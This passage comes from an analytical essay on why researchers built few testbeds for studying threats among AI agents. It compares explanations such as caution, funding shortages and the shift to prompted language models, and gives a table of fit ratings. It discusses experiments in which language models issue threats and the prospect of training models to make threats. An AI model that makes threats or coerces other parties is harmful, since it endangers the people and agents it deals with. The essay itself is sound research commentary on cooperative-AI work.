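The last explanation is that researchers lost interest in game-playing agents before they studied threats. If so, new learning games for studying conflict should have become rare as language models improved, and threats should then have returned in experiments where researchers prompt the models rather than train them. The dates fit this order. Learning tit-for-tat, Melting Pot and the paper on normative disagreement date from 2020 and 2021, Welfare Diplomacy from 2023, and the studies with explicit threats from 2025 and 2026.

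The newer settings lack learning because a language model can write a threat on the first attempt, so researchers can study how agents respond to threats without training anything. Prompting is quicker and cheaper than training, and the results apply directly to systems that companies already use. But these experiments can't show how an agent comes to make threats when nobody has asked it to.

The Center says it chose to move to language models. Judging by the dates, the rest of the field seems to have moved too, though not entirely, since the Cooperative AI Foundation still accepts proposals on reinforcement learning.

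### How well the explanations fit

The explanations aren't exclusive, and their weight changes over time. The ratings below are judgements.

| Explanation | Stated by those involved? | Fit for 2020–22 | Fit since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | No | Weak | Weak for prompted threats; possible for trained ones |
| Sparse reward | No | Moderate | Weak, since language models already know how to threaten |
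| Academic and funding incentives | Only the Center's wish for legible, collaborative work | Moderate | Weak for prompted threats; moderate for trained ones |
| Few researchers and little money | The shortage, but not its effect on testbeds | Strong | Moderate |
| Move to language models | Yes, by the Center | Does not apply | Strong |

Early on, a few people had the skills and motive to build a testbed, but they chose to study incompatible commitments first. By the time they might have turned to threats, language models had made the small learning games look dated.

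The next few years should help show whether caution or something else explains why so few testbeds were built. Researchers can now fine-tune open models cheaply, they could adapt existing prompted settings with demands and punishments for training, and at least one funder has invited work on how conflict-prone traits arise. If lack of time and changing fashions were the main obstacles, someone should soon train a language model in one of these settings and publish the result. If studies of prompted threats multiply and nobody trains a model to make threats, caution will become a more plausible explanation, even if no researcher gives it as the reason.
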